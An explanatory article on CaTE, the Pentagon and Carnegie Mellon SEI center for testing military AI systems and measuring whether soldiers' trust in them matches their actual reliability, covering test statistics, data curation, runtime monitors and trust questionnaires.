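# CaTE at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the testing of military AI

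## What is CaTE, and what was it set up to do?

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) is a US defense research center. It works out how to test military systems that contain artificial intelligence, and how to measure whether operators trust those systems as much as the systems deserve. The research and engineering office of the Department of Defense (DoD) launched CaTE in 2023 with the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. CaTE works with partners in the military services, industry and universities.

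The founders wanted to fill a gap in testing standards. In its April 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, Carnegie Mellon University said there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems." Psychologists already had questionnaires about trust in automation, and the military services had tested weapons for decades, but there was no agreed way to combine them so that evidence of how well an AI system performs, and where, could be compared with a measure of how far its operator relies on it. The amount of testing needed was also unsettled. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treated "how much testing is enough" as the fundamental question of its study of AI testing in the Air Force.

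### The vocabulary of testing and trust

A small hypothetical drone illustrates the terms that follow. It carries a camera, and software trained on thousands of labeled pictures detects vehicles and marks them on the operator's screen. All figures given for the drone are invented.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification calls for the drone to find 90 percent of vehicles in daylight, testers can run the software on daylight pictures it has never processed and count how many vehicles it finds. Validation means checking that the system serves its purpose. If the platoon needs to know whether a road is safe to use, and the enemy parks under camouflage nets not covered in the specification, the drone can pass verification and fail validation. Defense documents often group both with test and evaluation under the abbreviation TEVV.

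Testing also differs by when it happens and who does it. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it is effective and suitable. For the drone, that might mean a tired infantry squad flying it at dusk with a poor radio link.

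Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which someone can rely on it for a given task under given conditions. If a drone's software finds 95 percent of vehicles in open desert but 60 percent under trees, a single score for the whole drone would mislead. *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes trust, which belongs to the operator, as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Defense researchers were separating the two ideas before CaTE existed. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon's research and engineering organization, covers both.

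Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the drone in the desert but sends someone to look when the road runs through a wood. An operator who trusts the drone too much lets the squad drive past a tree line where the software misses four in ten vehicles. One who trusts it too little needlessly sends soldiers on foot to check open ground that the drone has already searched well.

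Averages can hide poor calibration. If half the flights are over desert and half over woodland, the drone finds about 78 percent of vehicles overall, but an operator who expects 78 percent everywhere will be wrong on every flight. To measure calibration, researchers need performance data for each condition and evidence of what the operator believed or did in it. Neither a questionnaire nor a test range can provide both on its own.

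CaTE's guidebook describes calibrated trust as a process in which people move towards an appropriate level of trust as they learn a machine's strengths and weaknesses. On that view, a software update or a new theater of war can undo an operator's calibration.

### How the center began

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, announced the plan for CaTE in late August 2023 at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, the pilot would have about $20 million in funding and would officially start before the fiscal year ended on September 30. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would sponsor it, and the SEI would coordinate it.

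The day before, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that the Air Force had just flown an XQ-58A Valkyrie drone under AI control and was asking for $5.8 billion over five years for uncrewed combat aircraft. CaTE, still a pilot project to develop ways of judging such systems, had $20 million, less than half a percent of that request.

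Sablon told DefenseScoop that she wanted to bring researchers and developers together with testers and the acquisition staff who buy systems. This might help in a case like the drone's. The engineers who trained its software know which pictures it learned from, but the testers may not. The official who writes the contract has to decide what evidence to demand from the seller before either group has found the software's weaknesses. Sablon also wanted standards for industry, so that a company offering a system to the Pentagon would know which framework it had to meet.

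Sablon's account of trust itself was looser. She called it "a validation conversation" and said that it evolves as service members train together. That is psychologically plausible, but familiarity can raise confidence in a bad system as well as in a good one. The slides from her office carry the heading "Pushing towards Warfighter Trust," which reads like a campaign for more trust, although calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it. Her statement in the April 2024 announcement was closer to the calibrated trust in the center's name. She said that people have to understand what an AI system can and cannot do if they are to use it responsibly.

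### The SEI, and the limits of its authority

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), funded by the government for long-term research and run by an outside organization, which may be a university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm. An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for US government purchasing), governs these centers. FFRDCs have their own subpart in the 2025 overhaul of the regulation, *FAR Part 35* (2025).

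An FFRDC differs from a normal contractor in that its staff can work with government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, beyond what an ordinary contract allows. In return, the center must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. This helps with testing AI, because the maker of the vehicle detector has less reason to withhold its training data from a center that may not use the data to compete than from a rival. The center must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The regulation doesn't require the same disclosure to the public, which may help explain why so little information about CaTE is public.

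Carnegie Mellon has run the SEI since early 1985. The institute is known for its work on software processes and, after the Morris worm, an early internet attack in 1988, on cybersecurity. It is one of only two DoD centers of this type affiliated with a university, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Secures 5-year Contract Renewal* (2025). Its sponsor is the same research and engineering office that sponsors CaTE, according to the university's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, which announced an earlier five-year contract worth up to $2.7 billion. CaTE is therefore a small project within a large and long-standing relationship. Carnegie Mellon describes it as the first hub of its kind led by a nongovernmental organization.

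None of this gives the SEI power to approve a weapon. The FFRDC rule doesn't mention weapons approval, but the limit follows from how the government divides the work. The sponsoring agency manages and funds the center and is accountable for its use, while the military decides whether to field a system and accept the remaining risk. In a presentation on how the Army releases equipment to its units, Benjamin Schumeg lists some of what officials look for, including a safety confirmation from the Army's own evaluators and proof that someone has either reduced each hazard or formally accepted it. CaTE can advise on how to produce such evidence for an AI system.

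Even CaTE's sponsor, the research and engineering office, is mainly responsible for technology development. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, uses the words "managing, overseeing, and improving" to describe that role (GAO, 2026). Government test teams also supply information for other people's decisions, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is meant to help them do so. A CaTE method matters in practice only if a program office or test organization adopts it.

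### Four lines of work

Sablon's office outlined the center's program on one slide of an undated Department of Defense briefing, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*. The online copy is in a folder from June 2025, but the briefing is probably older. Its slides name a "deputy technology officer" for critical technologies, whereas Sablon's 2024 slides, the Department of Defense's *Cognitive Autonomy*, name an assistant secretary. The undated briefing also describes CaTE as something the office "is standing up," which fits 2023 better than 2025. Both briefings divide the work into four parts.

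- **Metrics for verification and validation.** CaTE would develop standards, methods and processes for "evidence for assurance," meaning evidence that justifies confidence in a system, and for calibrating trust. The older deck adds a plan to merge these with model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a system's requirements and design in linked digital models. A requirement for the drone to detect vehicles under trees could then stay attached to the test that covers it.
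- **Experiments with service members.** Prototypes and simulations would help researchers derive requirements for both performance and trust. Sablon wanted to begin with qualitative data from tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a battle, and use them to design simulations. Later work would mix live exercises with virtual ones, where real people use simulated equipment, and constructive ones, where the people are simulated too.
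- **Workforce and education.** The plan was for degree programs and professional certificates in testing AI responsibly. Sablon said that her office was already talking to universities and would issue a broad agency announcement, a general call for research proposals.
- **Ethics and security by design.** Developers would guard against unintended bias and hostile manipulation from the start of a project. The slides also promise "operationalizing value alignment," a phrase that neither deck defines.

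The metrics and the experiments depend on each other. A trust score from soldiers means little without a measure of how well the system worked in the same exercise, and performance figures alone cannot show whether soldiers will use the system sensibly. The education plan extends beyond the one year of funding the pilot was assured. It is hard to tell from the slides what result would count as success for ethics by design.

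The older briefing also described plans for two centers under the CaTE name, a calibrated trust center at the SEI and an "Academic Autonomous Systems Test & Evaluation Center." The office would support and expand its projects "as funding allows." Sablon's 2024 slides repeat the four lines of work but leave out the academic center. It is unclear whether that center opened.

### Public outputs and present status

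CaTE has few known public outputs, and they come from different organizations. The SEI produced the CaTE guidebook, which covers the development and testing of lethal autonomous weapon systems. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) covers data preparation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, deals with measuring the trust of 114 soldiers. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing covers related topics but is not a CaTE publication.

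CaTE's funding is harder to trace. In 2023 Sablon expected to continue the pilot through fiscal year 2024 and hoped to keep it funded in the 2025 budget. She also thought that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has its own testing mission, might take the work "to the next level." Two years later Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that future CaTE funding would support the full interpretation of their soldier data, but they gave no amount and did not make clear whether anyone had approved the money.

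The leadership above CaTE has since changed. Emil Michael became under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025, according to the Department of War, as the DoD now calls itself. The department renewed the SEI's contract for another five years that June. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, which describes the renewal and the institute's achievements, does not mention CaTE. In November 2026, the SEI announced that Jason Brown would be its next director and CEO (Software Engineering Institute, *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO*, 2026).

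The contract keeps the SEI running but does not establish whether CaTE still has staff or a budget. No public announcement of new funding, a handover or a closure has come to light for 2026, so the center's current status is unclear. A budget figure is most likely to appear in the Pentagon's budget justification books, which break down spending by program.

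## Why are learned systems hard to test, and what does CaTE advise?

Most military software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Testers can read the rules, pick cases on both sides of each limit and check the results. For the hypothetical drone's vehicle detector, a training program adjusted millions of internal numbers until the outputs matched the labels on the pictures, without anyone writing a rule for recognizing a truck. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats AI that follows human-written rules as "just software" for testing, while machine learning may require new test plans.

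### Specifications and examples

A requirement to find 90 percent of vehicles in daylight leaves open whether a burnt-out truck or a car half under a net counts as a vehicle. No document can list the right answer for every grid of pixels the camera might produce, so developers use labeled pictures in place of a full specification. Any case missing from the pictures is then missing from the requirement.

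Testers cannot fill the gaps by reading the model. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most don't correspond in any simple way to what is in the picture. Testers cannot safely reason from nearby cases either. An aircraft's behavior mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur in most learned models. A slight change in light may cause a model to miss an object it would otherwise detect, and testers may be unable to repeat the failure because they can't reproduce an outdoor scene pixel for pixel.

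This weakens design of experiments, the standard statistical method in which testers try a well-chosen set of conditions and estimate performance between them. The estimate is sound only if performance varies smoothly between the tested conditions. Otherwise the method makes the system look more predictable than it is.

A measurable requirement can also reward the wrong behavior. The department's guidebook gives the example of a chemical agent detector whose contract rewards a high chance of catching an attack. Training then penalizes missed attacks heavily, which increases false alarms. If the detector sampled the air once a minute and gave a false alarm on 1 percent of clean samples, it would sound about 14 times a day, and soldiers would soon ignore it. Testers therefore need to know what the developers trained the system to maximize.

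### Test data and the field

Developers usually hold back some of their labeled pictures and score the trained model on those. These tend to come from the same cameras, seasons and places as the training pictures. If frames from one video of one truck end up in both sets, the score partly reflects memorization. *Scrub Data* (2026), a paper on preparing data with AI agents, includes checking for such leakage as part of the preparation.

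Even without leakage, the score depends on the mix of test pictures. The drone's software, which finds about 78 percent of vehicles when half the flights are over woodland, would score 88 percent on a test set that is four-fifths desert. A test set without snow gives no figure for performance in snow. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says it is certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

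### Rare failures and the number of trials

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. In an invented example, a new version of the drone also labels each vehicle as one of five types, and a wrong label counts as a failure. Testers run 300 independent trials and record no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the 95 percent upper bound after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

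The trials have to be independent, and 300 frames of one parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Four terrains, three light levels, three kinds of weather and five vehicle types make 180 combinations, so 300 trials average fewer than two per combination. After two trials without a failure in one combination, the failure rate there could still be as high as 78 percent at the same level of confidence. Running 300 trials in every combination would take 54,000 trials in total.

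If testers draw the combinations at random instead, they have a 19 percent chance of never trying a particular one, such as ambulances in woodland at dusk in fog. They can use statistical models to share evidence between similar combinations, but that again assumes the smooth behavior that learned models often lack.

Averages are even less useful when there is an enemy. A paint pattern that causes the software to miss a truck might occur by chance on one truck in a million. Random trials would almost certainly not reveal it, but an enemy who discovered it could paint it on every truck. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended that test plans specify how much testers will use simulation and how they will validate it, especially where adversaries are likely to deceive fielded models. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories said current test practice has a gap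 in evaluating the credibility and vulnerabilities of learned models.

### Evidence after retraining

When the drone fails in snow, its developers can add snowy pictures to the training data and train it again. Retraining can change numbers throughout the model, so the new version may handle snow but mislabel ambulances in the desert. Strictly speaking, the 300 clean trials count only for the old version.

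Earlier tests of the camera, radio and airframe still count if those parts haven't changed. Testers can also run the new model on the recorded pictures from the 300 trials, a form of regression testing. A failure would be a clear warning, but a pass is weaker evidence, particularly if the developers added those pictures to the training data or tried several versions until one passed.

Testers can also use the old trials to put a rough upper limit on the new model's failure rate. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Testers can measure disagreement without labeling any pictures. If the two versions agree on all of 3,000 fresh pictures from the same mix of conditions as before, they disagree on less than about 0.1 percent of such pictures. The new failure rate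 is then below about 1.1 percent, although confidence in the combined result may drop to 90 percent. But developers retrain a model to change some of its answers. In snow, where the answers differ, the old trials are of little use and testers need new ones.

The National Academies committee called for methods to detect when a fielded model drifts from its expected performance, retrain it, and evaluate it under both the previous and the newly observed conditions. This requires aircraft that can record sensor data in a usable form and send it back. Many commercial tools for this cycle are designed for a fast, constant connection, which forward units may lack in a conflict. The committee thought these units would probably need people who could retrain and retest models in the field.

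The committee found that in 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. Air Force systems usually pass developmental testing before they move on to operational testing, a sequence that suits a design that stays fixed. The few examples of AI the committee knew of, such as the image-analysis program Project Maven, had been added to larger systems already in service. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

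### CaTE's advice on weapons and data

CaTE produced a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it, and the SEI published it on April 11, 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a third-party research log that quotes the SEI's library page, the guidebook gives recommendations for developing and testing such weapons when they contain machine learning models, and emphasizes both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. The log does not include the recommendations for each stage of development, so it does not show how the guidebook handles rare failures or retraining.

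CaTE's other technical publication, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, deals mainly with the gap between the available data and conditions in the field. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues define data, the curation phase and trustworthiness, then lay out a sequence of core steps, with parallel paths where a team has a choice. For each step, they describe strengths, weaknesses, preconditions, outcomes and open-source tools. The report synthesizes existing academic methods.

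Three of its nine authors, Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, had explained much of the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory with support from the SEI, so at least part of CaTE's data advice came from researchers outside the SEI.

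In the 2024 paper, curation begins after a team has collected and labeled its data and ends when training ends. A trustworthy system must be "optimized for performance on the true distribution of inputs" it will meet in use. For the drone, the true distribution is the actual mix of terrain, weather and vehicles on its missions. The authors say this optimization alone is not enough to make a system trustworthy. They also accept that a team can demonstrate trustworthiness only as far as it knows the true distribution, and military secrecy may prevent it from knowing this.

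The authors offer twelve questions that data scientists can ask experts in the field about the mix and the data themselves. One is about missing values. If some of the drone's pictures lack a recorded position because of occasional random faults, developers can discard them. But if enemy jamming wiped out the positions, discarding those pictures removes the jammed flights from the data. The authors advise data scientists to plot the pattern of missing values and work out the cause with an expert before deleting anything. If the team instead fills in the values, perhaps with an average or a prediction from similar records, the expert should review examples of the filled-in values.

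Data covers a mission if each likely input resembles something in the data. A team with pictures only from tropical seas cannot measure how well a ship classifier works among Arctic ice, however it splits the data. It can demonstrate performance only for the ice-free part of the mission.

When the data cover the conditions in the field but in the wrong proportions, a problem known as covariate shift, the team can correct the mix. It asks experts to estimate the true proportions and how uncertain they are, then uses rejection sampling to randomly discard the surplus. For example, if the team has 8,000 desert pictures and 2,000 woodland pictures but expects an even split in the field, it would keep all the woodland pictures and give each desert picture a one-in-four chance of being kept. This leaves about 2,000 of each and discards about 6,000 pictures. The team can use part of the balanced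 set for validation and the rest for training, but the correction is only as accurate as the experts' estimate.

The general idea has some experimental support. In *Test-Time Coverage* (2026), researchers used unlabeled information about deployment conditions to select new training data for a self-driving system as it expanded from one city to another. The system drove better with this data than with data chosen by competing methods. However, a self-driving system does not face an enemy trying to defeat it, as a military system might.

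The definition of trustworthiness poses a harder problem. A model optimized for the true mix of inputs can score well overall and still fail in a condition that makes up one input in a thousand. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues partly address this with "selected characteristics," features across which users need similar performance, but a team can protect only the characteristics it thinks to select. For a classifier that predicts a ship's country of origin, a team could require the same rate of correct answers for military and civilian ships. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues also list a rule called demographic parity, which would require the same spread of predicted countries for both types of ship. The choice of rule matters, because even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity if the real military and civilian fleets had different mixes of countries.

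Teams have also begun to give data curation to AI agents, which makes the curation harder to check. *Scrub Data* presents controls around the agents that keep every data operation reproducible. This would help testers establish how the data changed between versions of a model.

### Worst cases and backup systems

The Department of Defense guidebook overlaps with CaTE's work on data. Test teams should check that labels are correct, that nobody has poisoned the data and that the data cover the intended mission. The guidebook recommends data cards, which are short records of where a dataset came from, why and when it was collected, and what developers did to it. For example, if a card shows that every picture was taken in summer, a tester knows to test in snow as well.

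The department goes further on rare failures, recommending that average and worst-case performance be measured separately. Design of experiments may be enough for the average. For the worst case, testers can use an automated search in which each result determines the next input. If the drone's detection score falls as fog thickens, the search tries thicker fog, then dimmer light, then another camera angle, until the software misses the truck.

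A search can find failures in far fewer trials than random sampling, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the trials are neither independent nor typical of the mission. A search that finds nothing may have missed the conditions that cause failures. The tools also depend on a simulated environment that officials have accredited, and a failure in simulated fog may not occur in real fog.

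Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error. A proof might show that no brightness change of up to 2 percent can make the model miss a particular object it had detected. Proving anything about vehicles under camouflage nets is much harder, because someone would first have to define mathematically which images show such a vehicle.

If engineers can't remove the failures, they can build a backup. In a runtime assurance design, a monitor continually selects either the learned model's output or a less capable but more dependable alternative. It may check whether the current input is outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. Over snow, the drone could stop marking vehicles and prompt the squad to send someone to look.

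If the model fails on 5 percent of pictures and the monitor catches 90 percent of those failures, failures go undetected on only 0.5 percent of pictures. But testers then have to establish the 90 percent figure, as well as how reliable the switch and the alternative are. When the alternative is a person, they must also consider fatigue, attention and response time. Because the monitor has to recognize unfamiliar or unreliable cases, testing it involves part of the original difficulty.

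Systems that keep learning during operation need repeated regression tests of both average and worst-case performance. The guidebook leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers autonomous systems separately.

### Scoring the development process

Testers can examine how developers are building a system before it is finished. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) proposed a metric based on this idea in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, and prepared the method for the Pentagon's developmental test office, not for CaTE.

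The metric consists of checklists on the choices made during development. The checklist for derived requirements, the detailed requirements that guide the builders, has 14 items. Some cover whether end users took part, whether the requirements include monitoring to show when the model needs retraining, and what the system should do outside the model's safe operating range. The test lead fills in the checklist with the program manager and other experts, and each answer leads to a recommendation for the test plan.

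One item that directly addresses changing systems is whether the program has a procedure for replacing a model with a retrained one. If it does, an AI specialist examines the written procedure during the evaluation. If it doesn't, the testers ask the program to demonstrate retraining and redeployment during live testing, and they note any risk to the mission. This prepares a program for retraining but doesn't establish how much of the earlier test evidence still applies afterwards.

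The slides are also unclear about what the metric measures. They quote an information-security definition of trustworthiness from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This has little to do with whether a detector works under trees. A program could satisfy every item on the requirements checklist and still field a detector that misses four in ten vehicles there.

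In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilot projects. A convincing pilot would score several programs early and then compare the scores with the failures testers later find.

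## How has CaTE tried to measure soldiers' trust?

A well-tested system can still do badly in the field if soldiers rely on it in the wrong places. Suppose, for illustration, that a targeting aid is right 90 percent of the time in open ground and 60 percent in woods, while an unaided soldier is right 70 percent of the time in both. Missions are split evenly between the two, and soldiers cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. If they follow the aid 85 percent of the time everywhere, they will be right on 87 percent of missions in the open (0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 70) and 61.5 percent in woods, or about 74 percent overall. If they always follow it in the open and never in woods, they will be right on 80 percent overall.

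| Reliance in the open | Reliance in woods | Overall reliance | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

Soldiers in the last three rows rely on the aid equally often overall, yet their success ranges from 65 to 80 percent. Overall figures can also lead testers to encourage more trust, because raising reliance from 85 to 100 percent everywhere improves success slightly. Soldiers would gain far more by trusting the aid less in woods.

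Testers also can't tell from a trust score, such as six out of seven, in which conditions a soldier would follow the aid. They need to know the aid's accuracy and the soldiers' reliance on it in each condition, as well as how often soldiers are right without it.

### Six events with soldiers

For CaTE, the Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center set out to measure soldiers' trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues gathered data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The researchers focused mainly on two weapons, a small armed drone and a four-legged robot that carries a gun.

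| Event | Soldiers | What they did | What researchers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Fought wargames with and without robots | Questionnaires and focus groups after each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | Questionnaires after each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used simulated versions of both weapons | Performance, reliance, questionnaires and a focus group |
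| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Questionnaires before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Ran platoon exercises with the quadruped and AI mission-planning systems | Questionnaires before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Used the drone (18 soldiers) or the quadruped (6) | Questionnaires before and after training, then after hands-on use |

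In the tabletop exercise, a retired general led the soldiers through two missions, an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They played each mission with no robots, then with the robots the Army might have in 2030 and in 2040. The 2030 force had four armed quadrupeds and five lethal drones, and the 2040 force had twice as many of each.

The researchers reused the tabletop terrain and scenarios in the virtual environment. They also built in difficulties and errors they had seen in the tabletop and force-on-force exercises, so that soldiers would face realistic failures. But they kept refining their methods and tailoring them to each device, so a change in scores between events could reflect changes in the questions as well as in the soldiers' trust.

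The researchers used the virtual environment to study how trust would vary with a weapon's degree of autonomy. They recorded performance and reliance as well as trust, so this study came closest to what the targeting-aid illustration requires. They have published no figures from it.

The live fire event could have shown whether trust follows performance. The researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups, whose drones dropped training rounds on static targets with different levels of success. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. Mezzacappa and colleagues call this "an important data point on Soldier trust," but by itself it is evidence about the drones' reliability. The quadruped malfunctioned too, and only four of its six soldiers zeroed the weapon (adjusted its sights) and completed a round of practice.

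### The soldier questionnaire

Researchers had validated the existing trust questionnaires mainly on civilians and on young personnel with little field experience. Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted questions about trusting a weapon in battle. A major and a sergeant first class helped develop the first version of their questionnaire. Soldiers chose between an AI and a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier who looks out for them) for tasks in which a mistake could be fatal. These included staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

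The team then ran a factor analysis on data from the force-on-force, engineering and virtual events. This statistical method groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and it produced four groups, or factors. One covered whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another covered whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third covered how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because its questions were positive about trust but had negative weights in the model.

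A negative sign can be an accident of the calculation, and the team didn't publish the weights readers would need to check. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust." They suspected that some questions were confusing and that some were "double-barreled," meaning they asked two things at once. To take an invented example, a soldier who finds a drone accurate but awkward to control has no good answer to "The drone is accurate and easy to control."

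The sample was also small, with 67 soldiers taking part in the three events. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of an online catalog of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, includes a checklist that calls for ten people per question. By that standard, 67 soldiers are enough to test six questions. Repeated answers from the same soldiers add data but cannot fully replace more soldiers.

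Mezzacappa's March 2025 slides, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, list only the first two factors. She may have dropped the weaker ones, but the slides contain no revised questionnaire or new test of it.

A companion paper, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives more of the soldiers' own views. It draws on four other questionnaires, each with between 10 and 140 respondents, and acknowledges CaTE's support. Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify and attack targets. The soldiers did not regard the machines as possible battle buddies, which casts doubt on a trust questionnaire built around that comparison.

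The team also asked how much confidence an AI would have to report before soldiers acted on its output. The average answer was 70 to 80 percent, but the two questionnaires had only 22 and 10 respondents. Such a threshold is useful only if the AI's reported confidence matches its accuracy. If the illustrative aid reported 80 percent confidence in woods, where it is right 60 percent of the time, soldiers following an 80 percent rule would do worse than they would alone. The respondents seemed to recognize the need for better evidence, as they asked for success and failure rates from similar missions and test results from disinterested third parties.

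### Unanalyzed recordings and later work

Much of the CaTE material is recordings. Researchers spent a month with soldiers, from before their training on the new equipment through the force-on-force exercise. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators' uniforms and followed the units with more cameras. These recordings could show when operators checked a machine's output and when they simply accepted it. In 2025 the team was still processing and analyzing them.

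No later results on trust have been found. Barth (2026) reported in an Army news story that May that the laboratory's data on autonomous weapons would go to the Army's Robotics Requirements Division, but gave no new findings on trust.

The laboratory did publish a related study, *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), in which 20 soldiers tried eight controllers for robotic vehicles. They used five of the controllers in a gunnery task with 20 targets. The soldiers preferred one gunnery controller but destroyed the targets faster with another, firing about as many rounds with each. The study was not about trust, but Cheng drew a lesson from it that also applies to trust, telling Barth that surveys of what soldiers like are not enough without measures of how they perform.

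### Older questionnaires

CaTE's researchers could draw on many earlier questionnaires. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) counts more than 60 surveys of people's trust in automation, robots and computers, of widely varying quality. The most widely used grew out of research for the Air Force, described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Its 12 items include "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system," and people rate each from 1 to 7. To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the answers to the five items about distrust and add them to the other seven. The scale scores 46 percent on the HRI Scale Database's guidelines, partly because its creators did not define trust.

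The single score treats distrust as just the absence of trust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, tested this with 503 responses from 91 people in six Army Research Laboratory studies. They found that trust and distrust were two related factors and recommended scoring them separately. A soldier might expect a drone to find enemy trucks and still fear that it will attack friendly ones. The split could also come partly from the wording and order of the items, since the five distrust items are all negative and come first.

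How trust is scored can change a study's result. Wright and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 20 people worked with an AI agent that classified people as threats. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning than when the agent filled them in. With separate scores for trust and distrust, the drop in trust was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change significantly. Twenty people are too few to settle which scoring is better. The team also found that several items were nearly duplicates and that the twelfth, about familiarity with the system, fitted poorly with the rest.

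Evidence from civilians is more favorable. In two studies of 270 people each, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) had participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly or treated its users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems and predicted whether people said they would use the system they had read about. The researchers also validated a three-item version of the measure, which would be easier to repeat during a military exercise. But the participants had only read about the systems, and people who say they would use a system may not do so under fire.

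The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses, seems better suited to calibration. Four of its nine items cover how well people understand the system, and five cover how well they think it performs. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) examined whether the scores matched people's choices. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of full cartridges and empty casings in an imaginary ammunition factory. An automated helper was right 90 percent of the time for half of them and 60 percent for the rest.

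Participants first chose for each picture whether to use the helper, and on average their reliance settled after about 15 choices. They then made the same choice for blocks of four pictures, with different penalties for mistakes, so that the researchers could measure how much risk they would leave to the helper. Participants' reliance did not correlate with the TOAST scores they gave at the end. Online workers playing for bonuses of up to a dollar do not represent infantry well. Even so, testers have little basis for using a TOAST score instead of watching what people do.

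### Whether testers should measure trust at all

Tate, also at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thinks testers should mostly make specific claims instead of talking about trust. He argues that the word "trust" covers several needs. A commander needs enough evidence to authorize a system's use, an operator needs to rely on it appropriately, and Congress needs a reason to fund it. A single program to "build trust" cannot meet all of these needs.

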